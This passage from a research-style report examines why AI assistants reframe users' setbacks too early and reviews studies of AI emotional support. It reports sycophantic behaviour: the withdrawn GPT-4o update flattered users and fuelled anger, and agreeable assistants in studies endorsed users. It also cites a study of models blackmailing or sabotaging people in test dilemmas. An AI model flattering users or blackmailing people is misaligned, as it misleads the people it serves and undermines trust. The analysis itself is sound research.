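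If a user writes that their career is over, an assistant trained on these rules shouldn't agree, but it also shouldn't be cold or argumentative. A hopeful reinterpretation meets both requirements in one sentence, so it could become the model's usual response. Asking what makes the career seem over would also meet them, but the model will do this less often if training favours complete replies. The therapist replies in Chi and colleagues' study, which soothed and reframed more but endorsed less, fit this pattern. But they came from a one-line instruction to act as a therapist, so they aren't evidence of what safety training does.

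None of this evidence shows that these rules cause premature reframing. Nobody has published a comparison of that behavior in models trained with and without the rules, and the approved examples show only what OpenAI wants its models to write.

### Does preference training favour agreement instead?

One serious objection to blaming preference training for early reframing is that people generally like it when others agree with them. Training on their preferences should therefore produce an assistant that takes the user's side, whereas a positive reframe implies that the user has read the situation too negatively. If this objection is right, the assistant should tell the invented user that the boss is to blame rather than that a new chapter is beginning.

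The best-known failure of preference training supports the objection. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI said the new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Reinforcing negative emotions is roughly the opposite of positive reframing.

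OpenAI traced this partly to a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably made the problem worse because it sometimes favours agreeable replies. Before release, offline evaluations generally looked good and the users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

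This insider's account of a real training run is valuable, but it isn't a controlled experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and fresh data, and it called its diagnosis an early assessment. It didn't report what would have happened if only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had changed. Still, the case is strong enough to rule out any simple claim that training on user ratings makes assistants reframe problems positively.

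Agreement and reframing don't always conflict. If a user writes "my boss ruined this for me", agreeing means blaming the boss, and people may well reward that. If they write "I feel like a fool", agreeing means calling them a fool, which few people would probably reward. A flattering reply would instead reframe the situation, such as "Those two years gave you skills nobody can take away". Training on preferences could therefore produce endorsement when users blame somebody else and positive reframing when they blame themselves. This is a guess, but sorting messages by whom they blame would be an easy way to check it.

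Who gives the ratings may also matter. ChatGPT users rate replies to their own messages, so they have a stake in hearing that they are right. A paid rater reading about someone else's problem has less reason to care. The outside raters in Chi and colleagues' study showed no clear preference between the friend and the therapist.

Developers may also have overcorrected for sycophancy. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawn update, OpenAI promised to refine its training and instructions to steer the model away from sycophancy. If a developer penalises agreement with gloomy or angry users, the model may offer a brighter view of the problem instead. But Chi and colleagues found that endorsing and reframing were barely correlated across GPT-5.6 Luna's replies (−.10), so replies that endorsed less didn't usually reframe much more. However, replies from one finished model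 can't establish what happened during its training.

### Telling the causes apart

Only part of this is established. Training models to sound warm made them less accurate and more likely to agree with false beliefs, and Ibrahim and colleagues showed that with a proper control. OpenAI's own diagnosis makes it likely that user ratings contributed to sycophancy in GPT-4o. The step from any of these pressures to premature reframing is conjecture. Each of the following comparisons would support one explanation over the others:

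| Possible cause | What to compare | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside raters | Strangers and the people who wrote the messages, choosing between replies with and without a reframe | Strangers choose the reframe more often |
| Sample replies | The same model before and after it learns from samples, and again after preference training | Most of the increase comes with the samples |
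| Warmth | Warm and cold versions of one model, answering people in distress | The warm version reframes more before it knows the facts |
| One-reply pressure | Models trained on ratings of single replies and of whole conversations | The second model asks first, and both its advice and its reframes come later |
| Behaviour rules | Models trained with and without the rule against reinforcing inaccurate ideas | The rule increases reframing mainly when users state a bleak belief as fact |

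Outside researchers could run some of these tests now. Ibrahim and colleagues' method works on models that anyone can download, so others could repeat it with messages like the one about the promotion and count the reframes. Comparing stages of training is harder because it requires unfinished versions of a model, and for the most popular assistants only the developers have those.

These pressures could also work together. A model might learn to offer silver linings from its sample replies, continue because raters don't notice them, and offer them in its first message because it has learned not to wait for an answer. Changing one pressure at a time could then make each look unimportant, so some experiments should change two together, for instance by training warm and cold models on both single replies and whole conversations.

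## What happens to people who receive support from a language model

People who get a more positive interpretation from a language model usually say it helped, and tend to feel somewhat better right afterwards. There is much less evidence that the benefit lasts. In the best trial of a reframing chatbot, its advantage over a group that only filled in surveys shrank by about half within a month. No published trial seems to have compared an early reframe from a model with a later one.

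### Judging replies to somebody else

The weakest evidence comes from people who rate replies to a problem they don't have. *Exploring human and AI emotional support through reframing of negative situations*, by Li, Herderich and colleagues, compared GPT-4 with trained people in experiments with a total of 3,740 participants. In the first experiment, both wrote reappraisals of six short, unhappy scenarios. *Rethinking negative emotional scenarios*, a summary by one of the researchers, reports that independent raters found GPT-4's reappraisals more effective, more novel and more empathic. Paying people to do better made them spend longer but didn't close the gap. *AI Helps Human Caregivers Reframe Patient Experiences* (Sidik, 2026) reports that only about a fifth of the human reappraisals did better than GPT-4's.

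One of Sidik's examples shows how little we can learn from such ratings. A friend promises to buy someone a birthday dinner and then forgets. The suggested reappraisal is that she probably had a busy week and that her offer shows she cares. The friend is fictional, so raters can't check whether this guess is right, but a real person whose friend had been avoiding them for months would know not to believe it.

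The experiments did not test whether AI helps caregivers, although the title of Sidik's article implies that they did. Amit Goldenberg, one of the researchers, suggests that a model could propose wording to hotline volunteers who freeze when a conversation becomes too dark. The idea is reasonable but is still only a proposal.

Professional raters can be more critical. In *Cognitive Reframing of Negative Thoughts through Human-Language Model Interaction*, three mental health practitioners rated reframes from six systems. The model that Ziems and colleagues had trained on positive rewrites of tweets expressing stress was rated least helpful, at 2.40 out of 5, while the best system scored 4.11. Their model was small and old, but two other small models from the same period scored 3.21 and 3.30 after training on practitioners' reframes, so the positive training examples probably contributed to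 its low score.

The University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026) describes five studies in which 1,233 participants read messages about everyday situations, such as being passed over for a promotion. Participants found messages from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro more supportive than human ones when the situation involved anger or fear, and about equally supportive when it involved sadness. Adding or removing a sentence that validated the feeling made no difference to how helpful people found a message. Specific suggestions, such as a breathing technique or a practical next step, made both human and model messages seem more helpful.

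This counts somewhat against the view that an assistant should always acknowledge the feeling first. But the test of validation was fairly small (196 people, according to the preprint *A Digital Shoulder to Cry On*), so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. People can also do without sympathy more easily when they are considering a situation in a questionnaire than when they have had bad news themselves.

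### Ratings by the people who received the replies

The 2023 paper on cognitive reframing also included a field study of 2,067 visitors to the website of Mental Health America, a US charity. Participants described a situation and a negative thought that was troubling them. A version of GPT-3 then offered several reframes that differed in one quality, and participants picked the one they found most relatable, helpful and memorable.

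| Quality of the reframe | Chose the version with a lot of it | Chose the version with little of it |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 39.7% | 25.5% |
| Specificity | 39.2% | 27.4% |
| Positivity | 29.6% | 38.3% |

Other visitors saw a single reframe and rated it from 1 to 5. The most specific quarter of reframes averaged 3.42 for helpfulness, compared with 3.12 for the least specific quarter. Reframes that suggested an action also scored slightly higher. Positivity was not associated with better ratings. These results fit the idea that people want a reframe to be about their own life, which requires knowing something about it. But the study measured only what people liked on first reading, with no later follow-up.

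The Harvard team also ran live conversations in which participants described something upsetting from their own lives and received a reappraisal from a person or from GPT-4. The recipients, too, rated GPT-4's reappraisals as better. In another of the team's experiments, people rated a reappraisal lower when told it came from AI, though not below the human ones. Similarly, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) found that AI replies made recipients feel more heard than human replies did, but that an AI label reduced the effect.

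Recipients also give high ratings to replies that merely take their side. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people discuss a personal situation with three versions of GPT-4o, without telling them how the versions differed. One agreed with the user, one stayed neutral and one raised objections. Just over half (54.6%) most wanted to keep talking to the agreeable version, because they felt understood and found it easy to talk to. They were no more likely than people who chose the other versions to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people likewise rated sycophantic replies higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more likely to want to return. Recipients' ratings therefore do little to guard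 against replies that merely endorse the user's view, even though recipients know far more about the problem than an outside rater does.

### Mood straight afterwards

The largest study of mood, with 15,531 participants, is *Facilitating Self-Guided Mental Health Interventions Through Human-Language Model Interaction* (Sharma, Rushton and colleagues, 2023), the follow-up to the Mental Health America work. Users wrote down a negative thought, the situation and the emotion, and the model suggested "thinking traps" the thought might contain, such as predicting the future. Only then did the model propose reframes, which the user could refine or reject.

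About 68% of participants said their emotion became less intense, and 66% said the tool helped them overcome the thought. These percentages have no comparison group, because the randomised parts of the study compared versions of the tool with each other. When people could turn down a reframe by asking for further suggestions, the intensity of their emotion fell by about 24% more than when they couldn't. The tool worked better for people with problems at work, and less well for teenagers and for people struggling with hopelessness or loneliness. Simpler and more casual wording raised the helpfulness ratings of 13- and 14-year-olds by about 14%.

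More recent studies have mostly found similar results. In *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (2026), people rated a stressful situation before and after talking to a reappraisal chatbot. The intensity of their stress fell from 3.38 to 3.09, or about 0.3 standard deviations. They also rated how demanding the situation was and what resources they had to meet it, the two judgements that produce stress in Lazarus and Folkman's account. Neither rating changed significantly, so people may have felt a little calmer without seeing their situation very differently. PsyPost's *AI-assisted venting can boost psychological well-being, study suggests* reports that some negative emotions also fell after people vented to an AI, so a fall in distress doesn't show that reframing in particular worked.

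Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Self*, studied how people felt when a model reframed their story. They asked 28 people, almost all graduate students, to write about a recent stressful experience. GPT-4o then rewrote each account in the first person, replacing gloomy thoughts with more constructive ones. Negative feeling fell by an average of 0.61 on a scale from 1 to 5, while positive feeling hardly changed (+0.05). But participants also found the new text much less true to who they currently were (−1.29 on a scale from 1 to 5), and it felt less like their own (−1.93). Part of that last drop was inevitable, since GPT-4o had written the new text.

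Participants' comments explain some of the discomfort. One woman, who had described carrying a worry until the last moment, complained that the rewrite "smoothed over all the jagged parts". Another participant said the text was so positive that it made "my dark side seem even darker". A third had written about visa problems that kept him from seeing his family. In the model's version, he found ways to stay connected and supported, which he dismissed as "empty talk". Reappraisal is supposed to be most useful for problems like his, which a person can't change, but the rewrite instead offered a vague promise that he could do something. Others liked their rewrites. One woman who blamed herself for a failure found it reassuring to read that there were reasons for it and that she could do better next time.

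The timing of the measurements in this study is a problem because Yang and colleagues took the first reading just after people had written about something stressful, when they were probably more upset than usual. Some of that distress would have faded within minutes, with or without a reframe.

### Reappraisal with and without validation

Li and Shih (2026) came closer to testing one part of what makes a reframe premature in *Managing Anger*. They asked 1,208 American employees to describe, in at least 80 words, a recent event at work that had made them angry. Each participant then exchanged at least five rounds of messages with GPT-4o, which always tried to reframe the event, for example by suggesting that a colleague might have personal troubles. For half the participants, it also named and validated their emotion in every reply. Li and Shih told some participants that they were talking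 to an AI and others that they were talking to Emily Carter, a fictitious expert.

| Supposed partner | Replies | Fall in anger (scale of 1–7) | Rated success in calming them (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Reappraisal only | 0.92 | 3.45 |
| AI | Reappraisal and validation | 1.18 | 3.82 |
| Human | Reappraisal only | 1.24 | 4.03 |
| Human | Reappraisal and validation | 1.49 | 4.30 |

Among people who knew they were talking to an AI, validation reduced anger by a further 0.26 points, or about 0.18 standard deviations. Negative emotion in general also fell slightly more, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The effect on anger is real but small, and the Manchester researchers could have missed an effect of about that size.

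People who received only reappraisal probably got several premature reframes in a row, because the model wasn't instructed to acknowledge their anger. On average, they were still less angry at the end than at the start. This is evidence against the idea that such replies usually make people feel worse immediately. It doesn't prove that the replies helped, because everyone received reappraisal, and anger recently stirred up by writing about it tends to fade on its own.

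The validation was rather odd, because Li and Shih told the model to claim that it shared the person's feelings, with lines such as "I feel concerned too", and to use exclamation marks. Plain acknowledgement might have worked better or worse. They also did not vary the timing of the reappraisal, since the model gave both validation and reappraisal from the first reply onwards.

Believing that the partner was human helped about as much as receiving validation. Some of this advantage may come from Li and Shih's exclusion of 87 people who didn't believe that Emily Carter was human, since these people may have found the replies least convincing. Li and Shih did not screen the AI groups in a similar way.

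### Distress a week and a month later

*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026) provides the main evidence on the lasting effects of a reframe. The trial randomly assigned 254 adults in the United States and United Kingdom who had been through a breakup either to one session of about twenty minutes with a chatbot called *overit* or to surveys alone. The chatbot ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

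The chatbot began by asking what had happened and how the person felt. It then looked for a belief that might be keeping the distress going, such as "I'm not good enough", and examined the evidence for it. The program kept the conversation at this stage until it had identified such a belief. The chatbot then introduced other explanations, with instructions not to sound dismissive of the person's pain, and ended by asking what felt different. A second call to the model checked progress after each turn. Menzel and colleagues separated validating from challenging because a model that has to do both under the same instructions tends to validate without challenging.

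These are the average scores on a 16-item questionnaire about distress over the breakup, for whoever answered at each point:

| Group | Before | After 7 days | After about a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot session | 35.3 | 26.6 | 26.0 |
| Surveys only | 36.0 | 32.2 | 29.0 |

Among people who answered both times, the difference in improvement was 0.70 standard deviations after a week, which is large for a single conversation, and 0.26 after a month. The people who had talked to the chatbot didn't relapse; the difference shrank because the others caught up. The session may therefore have sped up a recovery that was already under way, which would still be worthwhile if it spared people a few weeks of some of their misery.

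The control group didn't talk to anybody, though, so the benefit could have come from telling the story, getting attention or expecting to feel better. The chatbot group also saw their distress presented as a "recovery score", which may have affected their later answers. About a third of each group didn't complete the seven-day survey. Menzel and colleagues want *overit* compared with a chatbot that only offers support, which would be a much better test of whether reframing is what helps.

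People who reported a sudden insight in the session improved more, and in a statistical analysis this accounted for about a third of the chatbot's effect. This is only indirect evidence that the insights helped, because they were not assigned at random. One participant realised that they had been blaming themselves for the relationship when in fact "I was failed by someone I trusted". This new interpretation brought relief, but it was also a judgement of an ex-partner whose side the chatbot never heard. The judgement may well be fair, but it would be hard to tell from the transcript alone whether the chatbot had corrected a harsh self-judgement or helped to write a one-sided story.

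The trial also provides little evidence about support given soon after bad news. On average, the breakup had happened almost 18 months earlier, and nearly a third of participants were in a new relationship. The benefit didn't clearly depend on how long ago the breakup had happened, but so few were recent that this is weak evidence that the benefit extends to them.

Immediate relief often does not last. Menzel and colleagues cite a study of twelve single-session digital programmes for depression. Nearly all produced an improvement straight away, but only two still had an effect after four weeks.

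Trials of broader chatbots add limited evidence. *How Does That Large Language Model Make You Feel?* (Spichak, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, reduced depression more than being on a waiting list did. That comparison has the same weakness as the one in the breakup trial. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week randomised trial of the well-being app Flourish with American college students. The app mainly supported positive emotions, and loneliness fell faster among students who had the app. According to the coping research, people can feel more positive emotion while the hurt remains, so this result doesn't quite show whether the app would help a grieving or humiliated user cope.

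### Weeks of conversation

Most people who use an assistant for comfort will do so more than once. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a version of Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity so that its replies ranged from cold and formal to warm and friendship-seeking. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional matters or British politics.

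The friendlier models lifted people's mood just after a conversation by about 2.5 percentage points more than the colder ones, but this benefit wore off over the month. The friendlier models had no effect on final emotional health, measured by questionnaires on depression, anxiety and well-being. People who spent the month on emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. This tiny difference probably doesn't mean that the emotional conversations did harm, because that group's emotional health was about the same as that of a separate group who had talked to the AI only once, while the politics group's was better. The separate group came from another study, however, and Kirk and colleagues didn't assign people at random between the two. People came to rely more on the AI when they discussed emotional topics with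 it, and this gap grew from week to week.

In this large randomised study, pleasant conversations about personal problems did not measurably change how much those problems affected people. However, warmth is different from reframing, and participants talked for less than an hour a week. Advice seems to follow the same pattern. In *Tailored to you* (2026), Luettgau and colleagues found that people reported following a model's advice on health, careers and relationships after a twenty-minute conversation, but Ibrahim and colleagues cite this work as one of several studies in which emotional well-being didn't differ between conditions. This suggests that telling the user who missed the promotion to "wait for the next round" could affect what they do, even if it doesn't make them feel better in the long run.

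Siding with the user appears to have drawbacks that measures of mood miss. In their longest study, Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,364 Americans either discuss personal dilemmas with an agreeable, neutral or challenging AI over three weeks or use no AI at all. People with the agreeable AI felt more understood and felt better after each conversation, but at the end their emotional well-being was no different from that of people with the neutral or challenging AI. They were also slightly less satisfied with their dealings with real people, at 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70 in the neutral group (0.20 standard deviations), although they didn't spend less time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics in which the person was considering or had done something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship, so the study doesn't show what happens when someone has been treated badly and the assistant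 agrees that they have.

A separate experiment with 592 people suggests how this could affect coping. After one conversation with the agreeable AI, people felt more strongly that they had talked the matter through enough (by 0.26 standard deviations) and expected that making a friend or relative understand would take more effort (by 0.18). Someone who feels this way might not ask a colleague what really happened on the promotion panel.

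The evidence that endorsement sets people against each other is less certain. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, people who had received sycophantic advice about a conflict were less willing to repair it. The sycophantic replies also mentioned the other person's point of view less often. But in a further study with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people were no more inclined to blame the other person after one conversation with an agreeable AI than after one with a neutral AI. The two results concern different outcomes, and a person can decline to apologise without blaming anyone more than before.

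Studies of companion chatbots, which people use as friends or partners, are less directly relevant. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), three weeks with such a chatbot had no more effect on loneliness or social health than playing word games, though users reported a stronger wish to connect with others. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year and found that those who kept using it for companionship had lower well-being, apparently because they spent less time with people. However, only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered again, and users chose for themselves whether to continue, so the result may reflect lonely people staying longer.

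### The missing test of timing

No published trial appears to have varied when a model offers a reframe and then followed how people coped. Menzel and colleagues call for experiments on when to hold a session after a person recalls a painful memory. Some theories hold that the memory is open to change for a few hours after recall, so the proposed experiments would compare a session inside that window with one outside it. They would not test whether the user who missed the promotion should hear a silver lining in the first reply or the fourth.

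Part of the evidence therefore still has to come from experiments with human listeners. We can reasonably infer from them that a new interpretation can reduce later distress in a way that comfort alone may not, and the breakup trial is at least consistent with this. A reframe will probably also be more useful if it includes facts about the person's situation, since visitors to the Mental Health America website preferred specific reframes. The strength and timing of these effects may be quite different with a machine.

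One reason is that users know they are talking to an AI. The same words reduced people's anger less when they came from an AI than when they seemed to come from Emily Carter. Comfort from a friend also shows that the friend cares, and a user may not believe that a chatbot does. A chatbot that clumsily points out a silver lining might also hurt less than a friend who does so, because the user has no relationship with it to be disappointed in, though nobody seems to have tested this.

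An ordinary user who reads "This could turn out to be the best thing for your career!" can also close the app. The friends in Nils and Rimé's film study stayed in the room for the whole conversation, and Li and Shih's participants had to complete five rounds of messages. If early reframes harm people by making them give up on the conversation, researchers who pay people to finish it will tend to miss that harm.

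None of the randomised studies described here asked for more than one conversation a day, whereas someone who can't sleep may ask an assistant six times in one night whether their career is over. Each answer might be reasonable on its own, but Nicholas Jacobson, who developed Therabot, warns in Spichak's article that general-purpose models may reinforce reassurance-seeking in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. It is unknown whether repeated reframes have a similar effect on people who are merely upset, and research on a single talk with a friend can't answer that question.

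A trial of timing would be simple to design but would need many participants. Researchers could have a model offer the same reframe either in its first reply or after acknowledging the feeling and asking a question, then contact people again weeks later. If timing had about as large an effect as validation had on anger in Li and Shih's study, the trial would need around 480 people in each group at follow-up to have the usual 80% chance of detecting it. If a third of participants dropped out, as in the breakup trial, researchers would have to recruit about 720 people per group.

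## Which outcomes should guide a correction

A developer who wants to correct an assistant's premature reframing has to decide what counts as an improvement. Users might prefer the new replies, feel more heard, cheer up sooner, be less upset a month later, do more about the problem or rely less on the assistant. These outcomes can conflict, and the easiest to measure are not the most important.

### How two targets can favour different replies

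Suppose again that the user who missed the promotion has ten working days to appeal. A model could reply, "I'm so sorry. Some things aren't meant to be, and one day you may be glad." It could instead reply, "I'm so sorry. Does your company let people appeal? There may be a deadline."

If the developer asks users how they feel five minutes later, the consoling reply will probably score better, because the reply about the appeal gives an upset person a task. The reply about the appeal will do better if the measure is who still has a chance of the job on the eleventh day. It is harder to predict who will be less upset after a month, since someone who appealed and lost may feel worse than someone who did not appeal.

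The four replies from the start of the report would also do better or worse depending on the target outcome. Nobody has tested them, so the middle column is guesswork based on the evidence so far.

| Target | Reply it would probably favour | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| User preference | Cheerful or siding | People like agreement and can't yet know what will help |
| Feeling heard | Asking or siding | An assistant can make people feel heard by endorsing a false story |
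| Immediate mood | Cheerful or tentative | Relief may fade, and some distress passes anyway |
| Emotional recovery | Tentative, if its suggestion proves true | It takes weeks to measure, and many people drop out |
| Action on the problem | Asking | Some setbacks leave nothing to do |
| Later reliance | None clearly | People may stop coming back because they recovered or because they felt brushed off |

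Emotional recovery should probably be the main target because people most need help with lasting distress. But a user can recover by giving up on something they could have had, so developers should also check whether users take the useful steps open to them.

Reliance on a chatbot is hard to interpret without asking users why they came back. In the American Psychological Association's survey of more than 1,200 psychologists, *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*, many patients seemed to use AI alongside therapy. Frequent use therefore doesn't prove that a chatbot has replaced human support.

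Users' preferences and their sense of being heard still matter because a user who dislikes the first reply may not read the next one. But they are poor training targets, since people also tend to like an assistant that agrees with them.

### Acknowledging, asking and offering

The easiest correction is to have the assistant acknowledge the feeling before it reframes anything. Li and Shih found that validation reduced anger slightly, while the Manchester researchers found that it made no difference to ratings. Research on advice also offers some support. Feng (2014), in *When Should Advice Be Given?*, had 572 Americans and 540 people from mainland China read a scenario in which a friend gave them advice. People in both countries thought the advice was better, and were more likely to say they would follow it, if the friend had first offered emotional support and asked about the problem. But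 the participants only imagined the conversation, and advice isn't the same as a reframe.

Telling models to acknowledge feelings first may change little, because most already do, though the experts in *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* found the models' replies too general. An assistant could pass a test for acknowledgement by adding "That sounds hard" before the same unfounded guess it would have made anyway.

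Another correction is to ask what the person wants. In an example from *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), a supporter tells an exhausted person to push themselves to do yoga. The suggested improvement is for the supporter to acknowledge how discouraging it must be when even yoga feels like a chore, then say they have some ideas and ask whether the person wants to hear them or just wants someone to listen.

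People don't always want the support that would help them. According to Simply Psychology's *Dynamics of interpersonal emotion regulation*, people tend to get others to give them the support they want, which is often comfort, and when very distressed they may not be receptive to a new perspective even if they need one. An assistant that reframes only on request would respect users' wishes but let some of them turn down a reframe that might have helped. It could offer again if they return to the subject another day.

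The assistant could also turn the reframe into a question. Experts in *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025) recommended that peer supporters give advice more slowly and replace unsolicited tips with questions that let the person explore the idea. For the missed promotion, the assistant might ask, "Is there anything from those two years you'd want to keep?" The user can then find a benefit themselves or say there isn't one.

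A reframe can be phrased as a question without being tentative. "Couldn't this be the best thing for your career?" is still a cheerful reply, and the user has to argue with it. *Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) classifies what therapists say by its function rather than its grammar, so a question that tests a rigid belief counts as a challenge. Anyone scoring an assistant's reframes should also classify them by function.

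### Whether questions burden an upset user

One objection to responding with a question is that the person is in distress and came for help. Fonseca and colleagues point out that acute stress narrows attention and reduces working memory, so people can absorb little at once. To answer "What did they tell you about the decision?", the person has to go back over a painful conversation and type it out.

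*Social Support in Two Cultures*, which compares the United States and Japan, reports an exploratory analysis in which European Americans rated help with a problem as least stressful when they hadn't asked for it. Help with a problem is different from a new interpretation of it, but the finding is still a reason not to make people ask for everything.

Models can also ask too many questions. Baldo and colleagues gave three recent models transcripts of real therapy sessions, cut off partway through, and had them write the therapist's next turn. The models asked questions more often than the therapists had, and sometimes kept probing after the client had said enough to move on. In the forum replies described earlier, models rarely asked questions. A developer who just tells an assistant to ask more could end up with one that asks too many.

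But limited attention is also a reason to avoid long replies. A short question is easier to take in than a paragraph of sympathy followed by a positive reframing and six suggestions. A reasonable compromise is to ask at most one question per reply, make it easy to answer or ignore, and give urgent information without waiting for an answer. For example, the first reply can include "Some companies let people appeal, and there may be a deadline" without any questions. A trial could measure how often distressed users give up when they get a question.

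### System instructions and separate scores

Developers can change an assistant's behaviour without retraining it by editing its system prompt, the instructions it receives before the user's message. Chi and colleagues showed that two sentences are enough to shift how much a model endorses and reframes. The gap in endorsement between the friend and therapist roles was 0.19 standard deviations larger for people who were venting than for people seeking advice. A "supportive friend" setting is therefore riskier for users who are venting than for those seeking advice.

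More detailed instructions don't always work better. Baldo and colleagues described ten "moves" that therapists make, such as asking, interpreting and challenging. Putting the list in the system prompt had little effect. They then made each move a tool that the model could call before writing its reply. This roughly halved the average gap between models and human therapists in how often they used each move. The chance that at least one of four attempts matched the real therapist's move rose from 55% to 63%.

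A developer could adapt this by making the assistant explicitly choose "offer another interpretation" and list the user's statements that support it. But Baldo and colleagues at the health company Sword Health measured only how closely the models resembled therapists and didn't test whether the change helped anybody. Resembling a therapist also may not be the right goal for a general assistant.

Chi and colleagues recommend treating soothing, reframing and endorsing as separate design targets. This would let a developer notice if a new version reframes less but blames the user's boss more often. They also suggest, but haven't tested, checking replies for strong endorsement and adding a reframing step where appropriate. For an upset user, the added reframing could be premature. If the assistant has written "he doesn't value you" without evidence, it should delete the guess or ask what happened,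 because replacing it with "he probably had your interests at heart" would be another guess.

### What OpenAI changed after complaints

OpenAI's best-known correction in 2025 was to withdraw an update that flattered and agreed with users. By early 2026, users were complaining about comfort they hadn't asked for. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's New Update Will 'Reduce the Cringe' Factor* reports that ChatGPT kept telling people to take a breath when they only wanted information. Some felt "infantilized" and some cancelled their subscriptions.

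OpenAI responded in March 2026 with a new model. OpenAI admits in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) that the previous version could seem overbearing and make unwarranted assumptions about users' emotions. In its example, a user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco, and the old model begins, "First of all — you're not broken, and it's not just you." OpenAI says the new model goes straight into the answer.

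The new reply leaves out that sentence but still contains a lot of reassurance. It opens by saying that many attractive, capable people struggle with dating in the city, and that this usually isn't because something is wrong with them. It later says that dating there is harder for "high-quality people", and near the end that the usual causes are "not a personal failure". Nothing the user wrote supports any of this. At least in this example, OpenAI seems to have removed a phrase that annoyed people without removing the habit of reassurance behind it.

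OpenAI measured accuracy but gave no comparable figures for tone, only sample replies and a statement that it was still monitoring feedback. On questions in fields such as medicine and law, the new model made up 26.8% fewer facts when it could search the web and 19.7% fewer when it couldn't. In a very small test, a TechRadar reporter gave both models the same five prompts and thought the problem with tone remained (*These 5 prompts really showed how ChatGPT 5.3 still has plenty of 'cringe'*).

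Many of the complaints came from people who weren't upset. Cutting unwanted comfort helps them, but the same change could make the assistant fail to acknowledge when someone is hurt. To find out, a developer would need to test the new model on messages from both groups.

### Whether retraining carries over to new situations

The obvious way to retrain an assistant is to train it on good replies to messages like the one about the promotion. It would then probably do well on a test made of similar messages, but that wouldn't show whether it would also do better when a user's father has died, or on the twentieth message of a conversation about a divorce.

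The best evidence on which outcomes should guide a correction comes from research on a different kind of misbehaviour. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to stop Anthropic's models from blackmailing or sabotaging people in fictional dilemmas. They first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of the assistant behaving well in situations that closely resembled the test. Misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data.

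Kutasov and colleagues then trained the model on examples quite unlike the test. In these examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. This worked as well on the test with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. Training directly on test-like cases improved the test score but not the results of separate audits, so a developer could wrongly think the problem was solved.

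The quality of the examples mattered a great deal. Before training, a model rewrote each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and why. Misbehaviour on the test was 19% without that rewriting.

Something similar could happen with reframing: a model trained on a thousand examples about missed promotions might stop calling them blessings in disguise but still tell a widow that time heals. GPT‑5.3 Instant's dating reply looks a little like this, although OpenAI hasn't said how it trained the model. Examples that explain why the assistant waits to reframe, for instance because it doesn't yet know what happened, may work better. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, provide some further support for teaching reasons. Before the usual fine-tuning, they trained models on documents describing how the models should behave,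 and found that two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values depending on those documents.

However, blackmail and clumsy comfort are very different faults, and nobody seems to have tried this for emotional support. Kutasov and colleagues also think it makes sense to train directly on the problem for some narrow faults. If early reframing is mostly a few stock phrases, direct training might be enough. A developer can check by leaving whole categories, such as bereavement and long conversations, out of the training data and testing on those.

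Warmth can include several things that a developer could separate, so Almajed and ALdayel's finding that models trained on less emotional replies minimised less doesn't necessarily mean that developers should train for a cooler tone. The instructions for making replies warmer in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an earlier version of Ibrahim and colleagues' study, included both validating feelings and offering "sincere reassurance and encouragement". An assistant could validate feelings without promising that things will work out.

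### Overcorrecting into agreement

The main danger of any correction is that the assistant goes from offering brighter interpretations to agreeing with gloomy ones. If the user writes "I'm a fool and my career is over", a model that has learned never to sound dismissive might reply, "It makes sense that you see it that way. Two years wasted would devastate anyone." This reply sounds sympathetic, but it treats the two years as wasted.

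Reducing reframing doesn't have to make a model endorse users' views more often. In Chi and colleagues' data, replies that reframed less were hardly more likely to do so. The risk depends on what the developer rewards instead. Rewarding replies that make users feel heard would be especially risky, because agreeing with users also makes them feel heard. Even validation can be excessive, and one expert who studies ruptures found a reply like "you're absolutely right" a little off.

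A test of the correction should therefore include messages that call for a firm answer, such as the earlier claim that nobody who gets turned down once is ever promoted, or the post by the woman whose partner tracked her location. An assistant that has learned only to soothe and ask questions would fail on both.

Developers should also be wary of optimising an endorsement score too hard. Even trained annotators often disagree about endorsement, so a model could learn the quirks of the scoring system instead of better judgement.

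### A trial that could decide

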